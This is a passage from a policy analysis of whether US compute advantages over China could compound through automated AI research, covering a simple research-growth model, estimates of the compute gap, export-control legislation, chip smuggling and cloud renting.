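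His support for selling chips follows from this. If no lead compounds, then a Chinese developer with American chips is mainly a customer, and each sale takes business from Huawei and keeps another team working with American software. American market share then matters more than the size of the lead over China, because the policy question is whose technology the world will use.

Sacks's evidence was reasonable for its date, but it was about companies. Several American developers with similar amounts of compute could keep pace with one another while all of them pulled ahead of developers with much less. He was also writing before the gains in automated research that began around December 2025, so his observation may have been right about 2025 but may be a poor guide to 2027.

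Bessent, one of the administration's leading officials on AI, talked as though the outcome of the competition with China would be final, but he made no claim about how fast AI would develop. In June 2026, he told the Economic Club of New York that China getting ahead was a bigger risk than unsafe AI or lost jobs (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that China was willing to hold talks on AI only because the United States was ahead. This argument about leverage would hold even if the US lead were steady rather than compounding.

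Bessent was more dramatic in September, when he told the news site Breitbart that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, as reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He also said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. In an ordinary technological race the loser can catch up later, as countries have often done. Bessent's words make sense if a leader in AI can keep extending its lead until nobody can catch it. They strongly imply this compounding claim without stating it, and are the nearest a serving cabinet member has come to making it. But he did not explain how a lead would compound, and people can believe that losing would be final for other reasons, such as fear of a sudden military advantage.

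It is unclear whether these remarks led to the rule that Bessent's department wrote two months later. The announcement contains nothing that resembles his language, and the Huang scandal could account for the rule without any change of view about AI. A connection is still possible, because the dates fit and the Treasury took over work that normally belongs to Commerce. Reports in November also described differences between Bessent and Lutnick over chip exports, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

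### Congress and the December hearings

In June 2026 Feith urged the Senate to pass six bills. Most of them would widen the compute gap or make it harder to evade, so they concern the argument's first premise. Only one directly targets copying, which the United States must prevent for the third premise to hold.

| Bill | What it would do, according to Feith | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Write limits on exports of the most capable chips into law, and make Commerce notify Congress before approving sensitive licences | Compute gap |
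| MATCH Act | Press Japan and the Netherlands to match US limits on chipmaking tools, and use US authority over foreign-made goods if they don't | Compute gap in later years |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend the controls to chips rented through the cloud | Compute gap |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers add technical measures that detect and prevent smuggling | Compute gap |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign developers that illicitly extract the abilities of American models, and share warnings with the models' owners | Copying |
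| Chip EQUIP Act | Keep equipment from hostile countries' suppliers out of chip factories that US taxpayers support | None directly |

Feith made part of the compounding argument in his case for the bills. He told the senators that vast quantities of compute let developers train larger models and "run more experiments", and he asked Congress to turn the American advantage into a "durable strategy". He did not say that better AI would make those experiments more productive and so widen the lead. His main concerns were precision warfare, state power over individuals, and the export of Chinese AI systems to other countries.

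In early December 2026 Congress was still considering export-control legislation. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China wanted a law before the end of the year. The November rule had already done some of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to do. But BIS can revise a regulation more easily than Congress can repeal a law, as the diffusion rule's short life showed, so the bill's supporters still have a reason to want it passed.

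Both committees had just questioned Huang and Nvidia's chief lawyer under oath about whether the company had prevented the smuggling of its chips. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, as saying that Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip-making company". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) that the House Intelligence Committee had requested a classified hearing on 9 December about foreign espionage against technology companies. The newspaper quoted experts who expected tougher restrictions to hurt American companies and speed up China's search for alternatives.

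Some members were as interested in the government's conduct as in Nvidia's. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, asked on television who had approved the sale of sensitive chips to China and whether Lutnick had authorised it, according to *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). His colleague Mike Turner complained that the administration had withheld information the House needed for oversight. The Senate Banking Committee had arranged to question Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, in early December, and its chairman agreed to invite Bessent as well.

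The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) advised lawmakers to ask about espionage, the diversion of chips and export control policy. Most of the reported questioning concerned the first two, which don't require a view on how AI research will develop. A member who thinks that a lead will compound and a member who cares only about missiles can both object to smuggled chips, but they would disagree about licensed sales of older ones. In EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to chair Foreign Affairs in January, said that Nvidia would face more questions about those sales next year, after private sessions that covered both the H20 and the H200.

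## How automated research could turn more compute into a growing lead

The compounding argument depends on a feedback loop inside a single AI developer, whose chips run both AI systems that do research and the experiments they design. If these systems find a method that gets the same result with half the computation, the effect is the same as doubling the developer's chips. The developer can then run more AI researchers and more experiments, and it finds the next method sooner.

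In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links. A more capable model does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Any link can be weak. Extra AI researchers add little effort if they spend their time waiting for experiments, and extra effort improves the model little if the easy discoveries have already been made.

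Chinese developers can run the same loop on their own chips, so the loop alone doesn't determine who benefits. The compounding argument also depends on a compute gap producing a lead in AI that lasts or grows.

### A model with two unknowns

Let A stand for the quality of a developer's software, meaning how much it gets out of each chip. If A doubles, the developer can do the same work with half the compute. A simple model of research then has one equation:

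growth rate of A = k · C^λ · A^φ

C is the compute the developer uses for research, including running AI researchers and experiments, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more of it is done in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles the pace of research. If λ is 0.5, doubling the compute multiplies the pace by only about 1.4, because researchers working in parallel often try the same things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" for this reason.

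The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, but each discovery also leaves fewer easy ones to make. The exponent is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is.

Suppose two developers start with equal software, keep their compute constant and copy nothing from each other. Call the compute gap between them ρ (rho).

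- If φ is below zero, progress slows on both sides. The ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's rises at first and then settles at ρ^(λ/|φ|).
- If φ is exactly zero, both sides improve at a steady percentage rate, and the leader's rate is higher. The ratio grows without limit.
- If φ is above zero, progress speeds up on both sides. Taken literally, the equation makes the leader's software infinitely good on a definite date, so in reality some limit must stop the process first.

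The table gives the ratio for a compute gap of 7 and λ of 0.5. At first, the leader triples its software quality each year, a rate close to the published estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| φ | Software ratio after 1 year | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | Settles at 7 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 7.8 | Grows without limit |
| +0.25 | 2.3 | About 230 | The leader reaches the limit, whatever it is, in under 4 years |

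After one year, the three cases are so similar that ordinary benchmark data might not be enough to tell them apart, but after three years they are very different. The sign of φ therefore matters a great deal to the compounding argument, and it is hard to infer from a short run of data.

Even in the first row, the leader has a large and permanent advantage. It ends up with seven times as many chips, and its software gets seven times as much out of each one. But the software ratio stops growing, so the lead doesn't compound indefinitely.

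### How many months behind

The delay in the model doesn't depend on φ at all. Cutting research compute by a factor of ρ slows the whole process by a factor of ρ^λ, so the follower passes through the same levels in the same order but takes longer over each. With λ at 0.5, a developer with 1/ρ of the compute takes √ρ times as long. What the leader achieves in its first 12 months takes the follower about 21 months at a gap of 3, 32 months at a gap of 7 and 42 months at a gap of 12. The value of λ makes a big difference:

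| Compute gap | Follower's time if λ = 0.3 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| 7 | 22 months | 32 months | 84 months |
| 12 | 25 months | 42 months | 144 months |

These delays are longer than the capability gaps that analysts usually report, because analysts measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. At a compute gap of 7, the follower after one year has reached the level that the leader passed at about four and a half months, so an analyst would report a capability gap of seven and a half months. But the follower would need another 20 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would have advanced further by then.

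After two years the reported gap would be 15 months. A lead that grows in this way is not necessarily compounding. A car travelling at a steady 100 kilometres an hour keeps getting further ahead of one travelling at a steady 40. In the model, a lead measured in months grows even when φ is below zero and both sides are slowing down.

The lead's growth in months also depends on compute staying constant, which it hasn't. If both sides tripled their research compute every year and the leader kept seven times as much as the follower, the leader's first 12 months of progress would take the follower about 24 months instead of 32. The lead would last but eventually level off at about 21 months, because the follower would need that long to multiply its compute by seven and catch up to the leader's earlier level.

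The result also depends on whose compute goes into the equation, because research happens inside companies and a national total overstates what any one of them can use. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that the United States had about five times China's AI chips in 2024 but expected a lead of only three to six months through 2028. It assumed that American chips would stay divided among rival companies, so that the largest American project would have 15% to 20% of the world's compute, while China would put 10% of the world's compute into a single national effort. The American project would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. With λ at 0.5, the follower would need about 15 to 17 months to match the leader's first 12 months of progress.

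The model predicts a larger lead than the record since 2022 shows. IFP estimates that the US has about 10 times China's compute and that this gives it a capability lead of about eight months. In the model, two developers that were equal when the controls began in October 2022, with one having 10 times the other's compute ever since, would now be about 34 months apart if their compute had stayed constant, or 21 months apart if both had tripled it every year. Copying, which the model leaves out, probably accounts for much of the difference. Another reason is that people did the research for most of those four years, and a company can hire people without having more chips. IFP also expects that widening the compute gap to more than 100 times would add only "several months" to the lead.

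### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

One objection to the loop is that developers may not have enough compute for experiments, an obstacle Aschenbrenner raised. If the shortage is severe, the loop stalls no matter how many AI researchers a developer can run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how tight this bottleneck is. They assembled 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. A large increase suggests that compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily they can. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits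 progress, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, was 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily replace compute. The second estimate allowed for the fact that realistic experiments need more compute as the leading models get bigger. It counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could run, and gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore imply either that compute is hardly a bottleneck or that it limits research almost completely, depending on how experiments are counted.

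It isn't clear which estimate is right. The first is more plausible if researchers can reliably extrapolate from small experiments to large models. The data can't settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, since it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The first is also less secure than it looks, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently in one of their checks.

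A bottleneck in experiments lowers φ, which weakens the compounding argument. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find even for a constant staff of human researchers, which they consider "fairly implausible". In that case, a lead that feeds on itself is unlikely. But the bottleneck also makes chips more valuable. A developer with a seventh of the compute can run a seventh of the AI researchers and a seventh of the experiments, so it is short of whichever limits progress and can't make up the shortage by hiring.

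The AI Futures Project uses this reasoning to discount China's larger pool of scientists. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster because compute stays fixed. If the relationship follows a simple power law, the exponent on labour is about 0.47, so a fourfold advantage in human talent would nearly double the pace while people still do the research. That advantage would become negligible once developers could run thousands of AI researchers.

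The exponent λ covers labour and experiments together, so it should be higher than an exponent for labour alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter about equally. She reasons that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much research labour if experiment compute stays the same. By her arithmetic, multiplying both inputs by seven would make better methods arrive seven times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 1 and a delay of years. But her extra labour comes from researchers who work faster, and adding researchers in parallel helps less. A λ between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable guess, though nobody has measured it by comparing developers with different amounts of compute.

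*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks in automated research: human labour for tasks that AI can't do, and compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training the next model. Export controls affect the last three because they are shortages of chips.

The simple model also leaves out that some methods bring large gains only in large training runs, which favours the developer with more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. He argues that this scale dependence is unlikely to slow the loop much, because developers probably measure their progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time.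 But a follower limited to smaller runs would gain less from the same discovery, even if it learned of it immediately.

### Whether the returns run out

Economists often summarise the balance between AI labour and rising difficulty with r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, effort rises in line with software quality, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the model, φ = λ(1 − 1/r), so φ is above zero exactly when r is above 1.

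Forethought, a research group, estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It based the estimate on past growth in research effort and software efficiency, then adjusted for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers getting smarter. It put the chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, at about 60%.

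With λ at 0.5, that range for r corresponds to a φ between −0.75 and +0.36, with a median of +0.08. At the bottom of the range, with a sevenfold compute gap, the software ratio settles at 3.7. At the median, the ratio reaches about 13 after three years, compared with 8 if φ were zero. At the top, the leader's software would reach its limit within three years. Forethought's estimate is therefore compatible with all three cases, and its median is so close to zero that a small revision could make it negative.

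Better data might narrow the range, but there isn't much. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* turned partly to computer chess because researchers have recorded software progress in fine detail in only a few fields. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the ranges of estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all include values above and below 1, and the estimates rest on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs. In the discussion of *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that half the inputs to one part of Forethought's forecast were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and that the paper didn't justify its figure for the diminishing returns to parallel research (λ), on which the follower's delay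 depends.

Public records of discoveries give some support to people who expect the returns to fall. The METR note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including training small language models quickly, compressing text and playing chess. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, although AI had contributed to two of them. The discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities, however, had sped up markedly. Most of the seven efforts involve old problems on which people had already found many of the large gains. They may be a poor guide to progress at the best AI developers, which keep their newest methods secret.

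It also matters where the efficiency gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Better data counts as better software in the model above, but developers get it partly by gathering and filtering text, which automated researchers may not speed up as much as they have sped up coding.

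### What the acceleration of 2026 can tell

If φ were above zero, AI progress should be accelerating at developers that have automated much of their research. Two analyses from November 2026 look for this, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

The first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Davidson argues that extra AI labour couldn't have doubled the pace if a shortage of experiments had already been holding research back severely, so he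 rules out the strictest bottleneck views. He still thinks a shortage could appear later. METR saw no obstacle to more acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI's pace of progress also doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to automated research. Anthropic's pace doubled once, about a year later, and the same improvement may have been the cause. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* supports the link between reasoning models and faster progress, since three of its four measures of ability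 began rising faster around the time those models appeared. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time increase and is little evidence about whether progress compounds.

The analysis of OpenAI uses a more basic measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss is the average size of its prediction errors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI code they had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. This is striking because loss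 normally gets harder to reduce as it falls.

An acceleration that begins just as AI takes over much of the coding fits the compounding argument, but OpenAI's recent history could also explain it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the pretraining problem, applying the saved-up ideas and using idle compute would all reduce the loss quickly, without any help from automated researchers. The earlier data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a quirk of measurement, though Mowshowitz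 doubts it.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and stressed that loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, its second stage of training. That omission is large. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found that among freely downloadable reasoning models, ability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the best of those models improve overall. But broader indices of ability show no matching break in 2026. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, says METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

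Even if AI caused the whole acceleration at both companies, φ could still be negative. When AI takes over work that people used to do, research labour and the pace of research both jump, whether or not the pace keeps rising afterwards. Compounding would show up as a pace that kept rising after automation had stopped spreading and while compute stayed constant, but neither condition has been met. The evidence also comes from two American developers with a great deal of compute, so it does not show how much more slowly a developer with a seventh as much would have progressed.

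### If progress stays gradual or reaches a ceiling

Full automation might only keep AI progress going at its present rate, as IFP acknowledges, because ideas could get harder to find about as fast as AI researchers multiply. A country without enough chips to run automated research would then fall behind, but the leader's software would eventually settle at some multiple of the follower's level, as it does in the model when φ is negative. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating. If both sides sped up that much, each month of lead would represent two to three times as much progress as it does now.

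Rapid acceleration would give the leader a much larger advantage, but possibly a shorter one. In the table's third case, φ is +0.25 and the leader reaches the limit of what better software can do in a little over three and a half years. The follower accelerates the same way but more slowly, and reaches its limit about six years after the leader. If the limit is the same for both, the software lead then disappears and only the difference in chips remains. Such a lead would be permanent only if the leader used those six years to do something the follower could not later undo.

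## How large the compute gap is and how much of it controls explain

In the simple model of research, the follower's delay depends on the size of the compute gap. But published estimates of the American compute advantage range from 3 times to more than 100 times, mainly because analysts count different things.

### What the estimates count

The lowest figure comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It counted all chips equally, regardless of speed, and acknowledged that faster American chips make the real gap larger. The Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips. An H20 does about 15% as many calculations a second as an H100, so if all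 1.9 million were H20s, they would equal about 285,000 H100s. But CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so in that respect it understated China's compute.

RAND compared total capacity instead of chip numbers. Its May 2025 chart puts the United States' share at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4, although the accompanying text says "roughly 10 times".

The most detailed public count of China's compute is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. It estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI puts the world's stock at about 20 million, which leaves everyone else with about six times as much as China. The US alone has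 somewhat less than that, because the sixfold figure includes other countries' chips.

A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. These checks make it less likely that the estimates are off by a factor of several, but they can't narrow the range much. Counting in H100-equivalents also undervalues the H20 for serving users, so the gap in serving capacity is probably smaller than the gap in peak speed.

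According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news summary of an October 2026 IFP study, IFP expected China's compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. IFP also estimated that the US had about 16 times as much compute for training as China.

The compute gap between the United States and China is largest when measured by annual chip production. Feith told the Senate that, by IFP's estimates, the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's recent B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. But production is a poor guide to what developers can use, because Chinese companies also use American chips that they import, smuggle or rent, and American chip designers sell to customers all over the world.

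| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | 3 |
| ChinaTalk | Performance of the rest of the world's chips against those that Chinese firms own or rent | 6 |
| RAND | Total computing capacity in 2025 | 6.4 in the chart, about 10 in the text |
| IFP, through ServerNews | Compute for training, October 2026 | 16 |
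| IFP, through Feith | Production in 2026, United States against Huawei | 43 to 111 |

Leaving rented chips out of ChinaTalk's total for China would raise its ratio of US to Chinese compute from 6 to 10. Whether to count those chips matters more than most of the disagreements over numbers.

### How much one developer can use

CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one developer to match the best American models, not how much compute each country has in total. It judged that China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as many as the largest American training runs used at the time, and later reach 300,000 to 500,000 or more. But by 2030 a single leading model might need millions of chips, and CSIS doubts that China could get that many by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips.

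Tencent alone has since agreed to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). The Chinese government has also tried to pool the country's compute through a national network, with a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. CSIS calculated that five American developers had about 30 times that much at the end of 2024. But it counted each H100 as 4 petaflops, roughly four times the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. If the Chinese target refers to 16-bit operations, the American developers had closer to 7 times as much.

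American compute is divided among companies too. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. A Chinese developer would therefore need most of the country's compute, including rented compute, to match OpenAI. A developer with a fifth of the Chinese total would have about a third as much as OpenAI.

CSIS's test suits a competition based on individual training runs, but the compounding argument is mainly about experiments. Experiments can run on many small clusters, so a developer's total compute matters more than the size of its largest site.

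### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group estimated how much US policy could change the compute gap. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, in China or abroad.

In the first scenario, Donald Trump takes a transactional approach to Beijing. Chinese companies can still rent American chips, but only through the big US cloud companies. The compute gap peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times if China fails to expand its own chip production, or 3 times if it succeeds.

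In the second scenario, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. That doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap reaches 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if it grows quickly.

By 2030, the stricter policy makes the gap 3.4 times as large if Chinese factories do badly, but only about 1.7 times as large if they do well. In the simple model, with λ at 0.5 and constant compute, these larger gaps lengthen the time a Chinese developer needs to match the leader's first year. That time rises from about 27 months to 49 if Chinese production is weak, but only from 21 months to 27 if it is strong.

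Rhodium Group's ratio defines American compute by where the chips are, but Chinese compute by who can use them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally use data centres in the United States, and chips they use there would count on both sides. The ratio could therefore overstate the American advantage in the first scenario, where Chinese firms rent from US companies. It also leaves out chips that American developers use abroad, which has the opposite effect.

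Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the US government from committing fully to either policy. In both scenarios, Rhodium assumes that the government stops smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not yet done.

### Controls, money and better chips

American companies would have more compute than Chinese ones even without export controls, because they spend more. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. It tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Multiplying the fourfold spending gap by 1.6 gives a compute gap of 6.4 times, close to ChinaTalk's ratio and RAND's chart.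 By this estimate, American companies would still have about four times as much compute if the controls disappeared and spending stayed the same.

But spending might not stay the same. Chinese companies may have spent so little partly because they could not buy the chips they wanted. According to China Money Network, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could more than double their combined capital spending in 2026, to about $104 billion. It puts Chinese demand for AI chips at more than 5 million and domestic supply at about 3.5 million. Buyers who have the money but cannot get suitable chips face a bigger obstacle than a 60% price increase.

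The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that with no American chip exports to China and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below 4. In the most permissive case, where all other American companies could also sell comparable chips to China, China would gain 1.1 times as much as the United States. IFP also estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, and that Chinese subsidies could cover the difference.

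These ratios apply to one year's additions, so the total stock would change more slowly. The highest ratio assumes perfect enforcement, which no government has achieved. The lowest assumes that Chinese companies would find the money and that Beijing would let them buy, and the second assumption is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted H20 imports itself. Some of today's gap therefore results from Chinese policy, although Beijing might care less about self-reliance if it had never faced American controls.

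The controls' share of the difference in chip quality is harder to estimate. Nvidia and TSMC were ahead before 2022, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, controls on chipmaking tools have kept SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that produces Huawei's chips, at the 7-nanometre stage. The report calculates that even if Huawei produced two million chips in 2026, they would have only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. An estimate that takes the lower quality of Chinese chips as given will attribute to American design a gap that the older tool controls helped cause.

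The best guess from this evidence is that American spending alone would produce a gap of about four times, and that the controls, even with leaks, have raised it to about six. If the controls also reduce Chinese spending, they account for more of the gap. IFP's figure of 31 times and Rhodium Group's figure of 12 times suggest that controls could widen the gap much further if the United States could close most of the leaks.

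### How large the leaks are

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about as much compute as xAI had at the time. Epoch AI used two methods. In the first, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations, then allowed for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central figure is 25%, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

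The known cases amount to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused people at Super Micro, a large server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could later account for about 86,000. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China. The US government put Megaspeed on its list of restricted buyers in November.

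One new case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro indictment.

Estimates of the smuggled share of China's compute range from about a sixth to a third, partly because analysts divide by different totals. Epoch AI's estimate is a third of the chips inside China. ChinaTalk's is about 16%, because it has a lower figure for smuggling (452,000) and includes rented chips in the total. IFP also includes rented chips and puts the share at 22%, according to the Korean news report *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026).

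Smuggling has probably continued on a large scale in 2026. Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, say that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They estimate that public trade statistics for 2026 alone show at least about $11 billion of this trade. The customs category they used also covers ordinary servers, so they inferred from high average prices that many of the machines contained AI chips.

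A failure of the controls on chip factories may have mattered more than smuggling. RAND estimates that the chip dies TSMC made for Huawei's proxy provided computing power equal to about a million H100s, more than the 904,000 that ChinaTalk attributes to all of China's own chip companies. The two estimates aren't fully consistent, but much of what ChinaTalk counts as domestic compute probably came from a factory in Taiwan.

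Renting is the least well-known source of compute, and most of it was legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the amount rented is about 1 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million and estimates that the true figure is closer to the lower bound. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still trying to map the practice in August 2026. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

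The trade has grown. In the Malaysian state of Johor, data centre customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 and have since contracted for more than 2,300, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. People in the industry told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese developers now train models abroad and serve users from data centres at home. ChinaTalk doubted that distant data centres were much use for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data. The White House claims that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, which, if correct, is evidence against that view.

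Before the November rule, IFP expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Suppliers have since become cautious. 정 cites a report that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Moonshot AI expects that losing foreign compute would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. Though this is a company's forecast about its own business, it is some of the most direct evidence that rented chips affect the pace of Chinese AI development.

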